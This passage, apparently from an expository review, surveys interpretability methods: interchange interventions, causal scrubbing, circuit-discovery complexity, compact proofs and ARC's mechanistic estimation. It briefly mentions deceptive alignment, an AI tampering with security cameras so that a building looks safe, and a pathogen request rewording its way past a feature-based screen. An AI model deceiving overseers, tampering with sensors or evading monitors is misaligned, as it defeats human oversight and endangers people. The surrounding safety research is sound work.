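| Anything else | Some other quantity, or the swap disrupted the calculation |

A single wrong answer refutes the claim that L always plays the role of S, but the network might still compute a + b and store the sum somewhere else. An answer of 6 could also mean that the network stores a second copy of the sum and uses that one.

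An output of 12 doesn't settle whether L holds a and b, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so moving any two of them gives 12. L might hold a and c instead. The source (4, 6, 9) would distinguish the possibilities, since moving a and b gives 13, a and c gives 15, and b and c gives 16. Coincidences like this are one reason to test many pairs.

Even a million correct answers would not show that the network has already added a and b at L. L could hold them separately, with the network adding them only later, and every swap would still come out as predicted. Researchers could investigate this by looking for a smaller part of L that carries a alone. Other algorithms might also pass the same tests, a problem that is part of the question of whether the mathematics determines what a state means.

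Still, a swap shows more than a probe or an ablation does. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as a + b, from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Ablation, which means removing part of a network or replacing its activations, can show that the part matters, but not how the network uses it. A swap succeeds only if the network's new answer is the number that the algorithm gives.

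### From exact matches to scores

Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(base; L ← source) = A(base; S ← source)]

D is the set of base and source pairs tested, |D| is the number of pairs, and the bracketed expression is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. If 940 of 1,000 swaps match, the IIA is 94%. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means that it does so approximately. This holds only for the swaps tested. A score of 100% on every possible pair establishes a formal account by computation, while the same score on a sample is an estimate.

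For long texts, researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps. If 3,000 random swaps all match, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. But this calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the number of swaps in advance, so someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will be overconfident. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluation, in which the guarantee still holds if the experimenter decides along the way when to stop.

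The choice of pairs matters too. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy. Their main example shows how high a meaningless score can be. Each input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Suppose someone wrongly assigns the result for the first pair to a location that has no effect on the network's output. In 5/9 of all swaps, the first pair matches in both inputs or in neither, so the algorithm's answer doesn't change either, and the useless location scores about 56%.

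Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it would follow this algorithm. There are only 81 inputs, so their code could check all 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate results, and all 531,441 combinations in which both change at once. The network's output matched the algorithm's every time, as they had designed it to. When they instead trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm.

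### Swapping directions instead of neurons

If a network stores several variables in the same neurons, swapping whole neurons moves too much. Distributed alignment search, the method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, gets around this by swapping only what lies along certain directions:

new activations = base activations + R Rᵀ (source activations - base activations)

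The columns of R are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Suppose a network stores S in the sum of two neurons and c in the difference between them. The base activations are (3, 1) and the source activations are (5, 5). Swapping along the direction in which both neurons increase equally gives (6, 4). The sum changes from 4 to 10, as in the source, but the difference stays at 2.

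The search starts with arbitrary directions. A training procedure makes many swaps and adjusts R to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that this training changes only the alignment, not the network or the algorithm. For the trained network in the shapes task, the search found a rotation of the activations under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

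The search also makes the evidence harder to judge, because it is guided by the proposed algorithm and may itself produce some of the match. Testing the directions on new pairs of inputs guards against ordinary overfitting, but it does not help if the map is flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm. Mathematicians have proved that the test is uninformative with such maps.

### The same test on a language model

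Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the three-number example on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They trained it further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without a mistake. Then they used distributed alignment search to look in every layer for a, b, c, the sum of each pair, and the total.

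Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, only the total was left. No layer in between clearly held the sum of a and b without c. The hypothesis that GPT-2 adds a and b first did better than the hypotheses for the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to a, but not c, when it processes b. But its IIA was well short of 100%, so the algorithm a person would use was only partly right, even for a problem this simple.

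One hypothesis, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer. It claims only that some set of directions carries everything needed to compute the sum of the three numbers. This is true even in the early layers, before the network has added anything, because the directions can carry all three numbers. The trivial model is completely faithful because it leaves out the intermediate steps, so a high IIA is impressive only if the algorithm makes specific claims about those steps.

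They also note that an algorithm scoring 70% might be mostly right, or it might be a completely misleading explanation that happens to give many of the right answers. To address this, they let different algorithms explain different inputs and assign the trivial model to the rest. They call the proportion of inputs with a non-trivial explanation the strength of the hypothesis. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 short logical expressions. Single algorithms explained at most 50% of these with perfect IIA, while a combination explained 75%. Another combination reached 88%.

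These combinations are more accurate, but the procedure that builds them checks which swaps succeeded and then assigns each input to an algorithm that worked for it. The resulting lists do not explain why the model would treat one expression differently from another. A rule one could state in advance, such as "when a is small, it adds a and b first", would be more convincing because it would predict what happens with new inputs.

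The 2021 study had already tested networks on a harder task, deciding how two sentences relate. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A version of BERT got 88% of the test examples right and partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right and did not match the algorithm even partly. So the test doesn't find the algorithm in every network, although nobody would expect to find it in one that could not do the task.

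### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a different test, *Causal Scrubbing*, in 2022. An explanation implies which activations do not matter. If the explanation is correct, researchers can replace those activations at random and the network should do its task as well as before.

In the addition example, take the input (1, 2, 3) and the hypothesis that L holds a + b. Any input with the same a + b should work equally well at L, so the procedure can replace the activations there with those from (0, 3, 8). If another location supposedly holds c, the procedure can replace its activations with those from (7, 7, 3). It uses activations from random inputs in the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is right, the network should still output 6.

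The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each step it chooses a random replacement from all the inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Redwood's researchers prefer this to setting activations to zero, which can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. They summarise the result as the share of performance that survives:

performance recovered = (baseline loss - scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss - original loss)

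Loss measures error. In one test, the baseline was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers, so an explanation that preserved nothing would score about 0%.

Researchers tested a well-known explanation of how language models continue repeated phrases. If "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text and "Marie" comes up again, the model predicts "Curie". Supposedly, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) in the first layer records which token came before each token, and a head in the second layer then finds the token that followed "Marie" last time and copies it. In a two-layer language model, this explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. It recovered 86% after the researchers let the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and accounted separately for three heads that respond to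 repeated tokens.

More detail can also lower the score. Redwood's explanation of another small model, which checked whether strings of brackets were balanced, had three parts. The first identified the heads that mattered and what each one checked, and the other two described how the heads did it. The first part combined with either of the others recovered 88% or 84%, while all three together recovered 72%. A more detailed explanation has more opportunities to be wrong, so scores are only comparable between explanations that are about equally specific.

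Both methods copy activations between runs. In an interchange intervention, researchers usually try to change the network's answer, then compare the new answer with the algorithm's. In causal scrubbing, they try to keep the network's behaviour the same, then compare its performance with what it was before. Causal scrubbing also randomises everything the explanation leaves out, whereas an interchange intervention usually leaves those parts running normally, so scrubbing is a stricter test for omissions. However, it tests only whether the explanation groups inputs correctly. A location that held twice the sum would pass as one that held the sum, because inputs with the same sum also have the same doubled sum.

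Neither method can separate two quantities that always vary together in the test data. If b were 1 in every example, neither could show whether L held a or a + b. Scrubbing can also fail to detect that an explanation omits something important. Redwood Research describes networks in which one part applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses it. On examples where the rule of thumb works, an explanation that leaves out the second part can look better than it is.

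Buck Shlegeris, who helped invent the method, later said he still thought it was the best measure of how much an explanation had explained, but that he had been wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant. He also thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and said the poor scores were part of why Redwood stopped working on interpretability. He now recommends judging such research by whether it helps with a practical task. That would avoid having to interpret a score of 72%, but a method can help with a task without explaining how the network works.

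### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers can first look for the circuit that produces a behaviour and then try to understand it, instead of guessing an algorithm. The search space is enormous, since even a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out which versions of the problem a computer can solve efficiently. They call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve the problems they call intractable that quickly in every case. The table gives some of their results for networks of simple feed-forward layers, which are also a component of language models.

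| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to every example in one set and to none in another? | Tractable |
| Which circuit gives the network's output for one input, and what is one neuron it cannot lose? | Tractable |
| Do any k neurons or fewer give the network's output for one input by themselves? | Intractable (NP-complete) |
| Do any k neurons or fewer do so for every possible input? | Intractable, and probably harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
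| Would removing some set of k neurons or fewer change the output for one input? | Intractable (NP-complete) |
| How many circuits of at most k neurons give the output for one input? | Intractable (#P-complete) |

The first row describes roughly what researchers do when they look for a curve detector or a dog neuron. Finding neurons that respond to something is easy, but finding the smallest group that produces a behaviour is hard, even in a network with few layers. Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard, under all five definitions of "close" that Adolfi and colleagues tried.

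The second row is tractable because its requirement is weak. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one normally does not, so if someone removes the neurons in a fixed order, the output must go wrong at some step. A computer can find such a step among a million neurons in about 20 tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the remaining range. The neuron removed at that step is essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal, but many of that circuit's other neurons may be superfluous.

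*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which a simple search can miss a smaller solution. A network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and it always outputs y. It combines the outputs of six parts with XOR, an operation under which two equal values cancel out. Part 1 outputs y, parts 2 and 3 output x, parts 4 and 5 output x XOR y, and part 6 outputs 0. Part 1 is enough on its own, but a search that removes one part at a time can stop at parts 1, 2 and 3. Removing any one of these gives wrong answers, even though parts 2 and 3 could safely be removed together. Parts 2 and 4 together also produce y, because the two x's cancel, but neither works alone.

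Adolfi and colleagues think results like theirs explain why automatic searches have had mixed success. A popular method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues tests components one at a time and removes those with little effect. It runs efficiently, so it is unlikely to solve the intractable problems, but it is well suited to the tractable one in the second row. That would explain why some circuits look convincing on the test examples but contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

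Worst-case hardness means that no efficient method would work on every network, though one could still work on some trained networks. The NP-complete problems in the table can be translated into the satisfiability problem, which programs often solve quickly in practice despite its theoretical difficulty. This translation does not work for circuits that have to be right for every possible input. Training might also produce networks that are easy to search, but Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They recommend setting a less demanding goal or looking for a property of real networks that keeps the search manageable.

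It is also much easier to check a circuit on one input than to find it, since a computer only has to run it. Hadad and colleagues go further and prove that a circuit agrees with the network over a continuous range of inputs:

|circuit(z) - network(z)| ≤ δ, for every input z within a distance ε of a chosen example

One method connects the circuit and the full network to the same input and uses a verification program to calculate how far apart their outputs can get. The method can also prove that the circuit keeps working whatever values the rest of the network takes over a range of inputs. In tests on image networks, circuits found by the usual sampling methods could fail after extremely small changes to the input, while circuits found by this method came with a proof. The proof covers only inputs close to the chosen examples, and it shows which parts of the network are enough without explaining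 what they compute.

### Where the algorithm comes from

The main advantage of these tests is that other people can repeat them. Two researchers may look at the same images and disagree about whether a neuron responds to cats or to V shapes. But if one of them publishes an algorithm, an alignment map and a list of swaps, the other can run the same swaps and see which ones fail, even without sharing the first researcher's intuitions or finding the explanation plausible.

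However, researchers have to propose an explanation before they can test it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers must choose which hypotheses to test, and may miss real structure if they choose the wrong ones. In the addition example, someone had to think of adding a and b first. If the network had used a method no one had thought of, all the proposed algorithms could have failed without giving much indication of the right one.

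Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the simpler model directly from measurements of the detailed one. They assume that the causal connections in the detailed system are low-rank, which roughly means that a small number of hidden variables can account for them. They prove that, under this assumption, the hidden variables form a causal abstraction, and they give conditions under which the data determine the variables. These proofs do not establish whether large language models satisfy the assumption.

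A method like this could replace the person who proposes the algorithm, but someone still has to name its variables, for example by deciding that one of them is "the sum of the first two numbers". The tests check only the calculations attached to a name, not the name itself. If a researcher renamed S "the shopping bill so far", every swap would give the same result as before.

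## Measuring understanding by proofs and estimates

Another way to judge an explanation is by how much calculation it saves, which doesn't depend on how the variables are named. Anyone can find out how often a network is right by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands the network should be able to find out nearly as much with far fewer calculations, and the size of this saving can serve as a measure of understanding. Some researchers want a proof, which guarantees a minimum level of performance. Others accept an estimate based on how the network works rather than on a sample of its answers.

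The main argument for making such guarantees the goal of interpretability is that testing can miss rare failures. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the problem 99.9% of the time. A network might also behave well in training and testing but pursue other aims later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Its good test results would then be little evidence of how it would behave later.

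### A proof about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried out the idea on 151 networks trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network was a language model cut down to a single attention step, and each was trained from different starting weights. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs right.

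The researchers first worked out the mechanism in the usual way, by examining the weights of one network. The attention step divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number smaller by 1. For the numbers 20, 21, 22 and 23, in any order, the shares are about 2%, 6%, 21% and 71%. The network then raises each number's score roughly in line with the attention it received, so 23 gets the highest score.

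To turn this into a guarantee, they proved statements of the form

(1/64⁴) × Σ 1[N(t) = max(t)] ≥ b

Here N(t) is the network's answer for the input t, so the left side is its accuracy, and b is the guaranteed minimum. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this type, outputs a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The second is the record of running that program on a particular network to get b. This record makes up almost the whole proof, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

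They devised 102 ways of doing this. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks. The last column gives how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe a network's behaviour completely, assuming the explanation is right.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approx.) | Numbers left unexplained (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 2³⁰ |
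| Use the division into attention and copying | 95.31% | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the way attention grows with size | 70.2% | 2²¹, or 2 million | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cruder bookkeeping | 34.9% | 2²¹, or 2 million | 2¹³ |

Running every input requires no understanding. The proof in the second row checks only simple inputs. Take the input (10, 25, 40, 7). Gross and colleagues show that the network must get it right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as (10, 10, 40, 7) and (25, 25, 40, 7). These have the same largest number and the same last number, and the remaining places hold copies of a single number. Roughly, 10 and 25 together cannot push the network toward a wrong answer more than two copies of the worse one could. Checking only the simpler inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

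The proof in the third row goes further by grouping all the numbers far enough below the largest, since small numbers get little attention, and assuming that the network gets the worst of them. This proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is 25 points lower. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see such proofs as a way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The proofs also cover every input, unlike those of Hadad and colleagues, which hold only near chosen examples.

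### Assuming the worst

A proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing replaces the unexplained parts of a network at random, which shows what typically happens without them. Gross and colleagues in effect replace them with whatever would lower the network's performance most.

Bounding each term separately can waste a lot of information. Suppose a network's margin over a wrong answer is the sum of two terms, y and 10 - y, where y is either 0 or 10. The sum is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each term guarantees only a margin of 0, because it uses y = 0 for the first term and y = 10 for the second. Gross and colleagues reduced this waste by keeping the parts that vary together in the same term. The change raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

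They also found that a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee. Some of their proofs treat the attention calculation as one simple pattern and bound the rest. In networks where that pattern was more dominant, these proofs guaranteed higher accuracy without being longer. The relationship was moderate and accounted for 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

The most serious problem is that worst-case errors accumulate. The attention calculation multiplies several tables of numbers together. Simplifying the final product causes little error. Simplifying each table first would take less computation, but the proof must then assume that the small errors combine in the most harmful way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. In practice, the errors mostly do not build up. Gross and colleagues suspect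 that there is often no short, understandable reason for this, which would mean that some facts about a network's accuracy have no compact proof.

They also acknowledge that their networks had no feed-forward layers, that they could not much shorten the part of the proof about copying, and that they learned nothing really new about the networks from the proofs.

### Larger networks

Later researchers did learn from proofs, both when they succeeded and when they failed. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that combine symmetries, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. It found that earlier researchers who claimed to understand these networks had missed much of the internal structure. Its own explanation led to proofs for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not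 to fit the explanation.

These proofs still needed people to write them for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically, at least in principle, from a crosscoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. The proof tracks how far the description can drift from the network:

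error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error at that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 for every layer, an error of 0.001 could grow to more than a million over 30 layers. For a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful limit within a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole network.

Part of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer, the crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty. This doesn't yet produce a proof for the whole model, but it reduces the worst-case assumptions a proof would need.

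Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied proofs to the explanations themselves. Researchers often read a language model's features off a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, a similar network that they train to imitate a feed-forward step. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder δ-equivalent to the original step if

|original(h)ᵢ - transcoder(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ, for every h in a set H and every position i

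The set H contains activations that could result from rewording a sentence. In one example, someone screens requests by looking at which features they activate. A request to culture a pathogen activates features for pathogens, but after a slight rewording the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the request gets through.

Ladner and Althoff found substantial gaps in every layer of GPT-2 for both transcoders and sparse autoencoders, with larger gaps in later layers. Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with verification in mind cut the proved limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after rewording. The cause may be GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token 21% of the time. The guarantee also covers only one layer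 at a time, because current verification programs cannot follow a whole set of inputs through the full model. They instead built H around activations computed from particular rewordings.

### Estimates that do not generalise from samples

Gross and colleagues suggested that replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones might avoid the accumulation of errors. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group that funded their project, works mainly on this approach. The center relies on heuristic arguments, approximations that nobody has rigorously justified. A common one is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

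The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how much testing this can save. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Someone who knows how the disaster comes about can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply the results. But if the conditions actually tend to occur together, the product could be far too low.

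Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by one of them, illustrates this with the problem of finding what fraction of the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and -1 otherwise, and let S be the average of λ over all 2³⁰ numbers. The fraction is then (1 + S)/2.

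Suppose someone checks m = 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of factors and 480 an odd number, so the values of λ add up to 40. There are two ways to estimate S:

- Sampling: (1/m) × 40 = 0.04, which makes the fraction 52%.
- Mechanistic: (1/2³⁰) × 40 ≈ 0.00000004, which makes it 50.000002%.

The sampling estimate assumes that the other billion or so numbers resemble the thousand tested. The mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that even and odd are equally likely and that the result for each number is independent of the others. Each tested number therefore contributes only its own result, and the untested ones contribute zero.

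If λ behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, S is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003. A sample of 1,000 has a typical error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, so it is about a thousand times less accurate than guessing zero. According to the account, mathematicians had proved that λ averages to zero in the long run, but not that its values behave as if independent, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

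The same method can fail badly. If λ were +1 for every number, the sample would give the correct average of 1, while the mechanistic estimate would be 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. The Center replies that such a regularity would have to have a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. The general claim, which it calls the No-Coincidence Principle, is that any sufficiently surprising pattern has a structural reason behind it.

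### The Matching Sampling Principle

The Center developed this idea into a conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle. It claims that every type of network has an estimator G, and every network of that type has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's weights. With the weights θ and the explanation, the estimator has to satisfy three conditions for any tolerance ε. It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs. It is mechanistic. And its average squared error is no larger than sampling would give:

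E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) - E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

M is the network, and its input consists of c and x. E stands for an average and Var for the variance. The estimator knows c and has to estimate the average output over all values of x. Because c varies at random, the explanation has to contain information that helps estimate many different averages. Without c, there would be only one average to estimate, and the "explanation" could simply be that average.

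*Competing with sampling* explains why this might be possible. For example, a program might read 100 bits and output 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random tests would reveal the difference. It might arise because parts of the program reuse the same bits and so produce related results, which the explanation can point out. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give an output of 1. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination.

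The principle does not require that a person understand the explanation. The Center expects explanations to be written in a formal language, and they may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, the Center's Jacob Hilton presents the principle as a possible definition of mechanistic interpretability. That would be a large change, since an explanation could count as successful even if it completely failed de Regt's test of intelligibility.

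### Random networks and tiny trained ones

The Center has proved a version of the principle for feed-forward networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating the average output without running the network on any input. Suppose a unit in the first layer has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the unit turns negative sums into zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Units in later layers share inputs, so their activations are related and no longer follow an exact bell curve. To account for this, the method updates cumulants from one layer to the next. Cumulants are a family of statistics that starts with means, variances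 and covariances.

For networks with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε is small enough. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial. In experiments with more common units, 256 in each of four hidden layers, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed. Its advantage was greater for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than a comparable sample could detect, with errors below 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not tuned it to the hardware. More importantly, it depends on the weights being random, and training introduces relationships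 that it does not track.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, shows how hard the step to trained networks is. Some of these networks are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The Center's researchers fully explained one with 10 weights, which handles lists of two. Its possible inputs fall into six regions, and in each region the network compares the two numbers by a simple formula. From these formulas the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

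They also judge whether an explanation is complete, using a method they call surprise accounting. Learning something that could equally well have gone either way, such as the result of a coin toss, adds one bit of surprise. Their explanation relied on the signs of the 10 weights and 4 comparisons of size (14 bits), 4 further comparisons (4 bits), and two near-equalities accurate to 1 part in 2¹¹ (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. An explanation is complete if its total is no greater than the amount of selection that training carried out, and they think it plausible that theirs meets this standard. Checking a much deeper network region by region would not count as understanding it, because the number of regions, and so the surprise, grows exponentially with depth.

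The researchers more or less understood a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432, which works on lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. In the larger network, they found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that keep track of the largest with one number left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time. A handmade replica was strong evidence for the description of the curve detectors, but the Center does not consider such a replica enough. Most of the trained network's neurons had no known counterpart in the handmade one, and the researchers could not use what they knew to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

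### What still depends on words

Two of the principle's three conditions are mathematical. The third requires the estimator to be mechanistic, a term the Center admits has no clear definition. *Competing with sampling* gives the rule of thumb that mechanistic methods avoid random sampling, but says this is not entirely correct. The 2026 account allows an estimator to choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the unexamined cases are similar.

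This gap mattered in a public contest that the Alignment Research Center held in 2026 for better estimates on random networks. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than the sampling benchmark. It uses a fixed set of input points, chosen without looking at the network. The points aren't random, so the method passes the rule of thumb, but it still relies on the network's behaviour at a limited number of points. The Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside separate prizes for the method that the Center thinks most improves understanding, whatever its score, so people still have to judge what counts as understanding.

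A larger part of the programme has no mathematical statement. The Center would like to detect when a network gets a good result "for the wrong reasons". For example, an AI system that has to keep a building safe might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. If researchers knew why the system normally does well, they might notice when a good result came about in some other way. According to the 2026 account, this idea makes sense in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and its author cannot explain how it would work. This part of the programme is mostly on hold.

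### Obfuscated programs

Even if every network has a suitable explanation, it may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs without changing what they do. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one was scrambled. The Center's account describes this as hiding everything except the program's inputs and outputs, which is slightly stronger than the standard definition. Under either definition, studying the finished weights of a network scrambled this way could not reveal which of two equivalent procedures it used.

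There is no evidence that ordinary training scrambles networks in this way. But the Center wants methods that would work even on a network that conceals what it is doing, so it can't ignore the worst case. Its plan is to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. A second version of the Matching Sampling Principle is the claim that producing an explanation this way takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If the Center is right that watching training is necessary, an outside inspector who received only the finished weights could not explain the network.

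### Proofs and understanding

Mathematicians also dispute whether a proof amounts to understanding. In September 2026, after AI systems had solved a series of famous problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration. The declaration, published in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because people needed new ideas to do it, and then spent years simplifying and teaching those ideas. The medallists fear that a flood of results without this work could damage the field. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston making a similar point: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

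Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that understanding is what matters but says that the standards for it change, just as the standards for a valid proof do. One of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that, at thousands of pages, is too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with each other's work.

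The medallists' objection applies to a proof that runs a network on 16,777,216 inputs, because it proves the network's exact accuracy without explaining it. Supporters of compact proofs can reply that this is why they measure length. Nobody could have written the proof that is four million times shorter without knowing how the network divides the computation. If short proofs require insight, a proof's length is a better sign of understanding than its mere existence.

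However, even the shortest proofs in the table that guarantee anything useful involve about two million operations, which nobody would read. A person can follow the mathematical argument that the program's output is always a valid minimum, and the description of attention and copying that suggested it. People first arrived at the description by finding patterns in the weights. The proof then showed how much of the network's accuracy the description could account for. The Center's explanations might have no such readable part. *AlgZoo* calls the approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

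A guarantee that nobody understands could still be very useful. Someone deciding whether to put an AI system in charge of a power station might reasonably prefer a proved limit on its failure rate to a clear explanation that could be wrong. But the proof needs an exact definition of failure, and choosing one takes understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues more generally that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Gross and colleagues could define success in one line because there is never any doubt about which of four numbers is largest. According to the 2026 account, the Center has spent very little time lately on the corresponding definition for a powerful AI system, and no short set of mathematical rules has yet captured morality well.

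## Philosophical accounts of what a network believes and means

An AI system might tamper with a building's security cameras because it wants the building to look safe, or because it mistakenly believes the cameras are broken. People naturally describe this difference in terms of what the system wants and believes. Philosophers have long studied what makes such descriptions true of people and animals, and some now apply the same theories to neural networks.

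### From active concepts to beliefs and goals

Tools such as sparse autoencoders can list the concepts active in a network at a given moment. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why such a list is not yet an account of reasoning. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the full statement would not be enough either, because a system that represents the statement that a war has started might believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it only to work out what would follow.

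In philosophy, a proposition is what a statement expresses, and propositional attitudes are states such as believing it or wanting it to be true. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining a system through its propositional attitudes. Some attitudes come in degrees, such as being 25% confident that it will rain. Attitudes can also be active, such as a judgement someone is making now, or dormant, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the activations would hold the active attitudes and the weights would hold the dormant ones.

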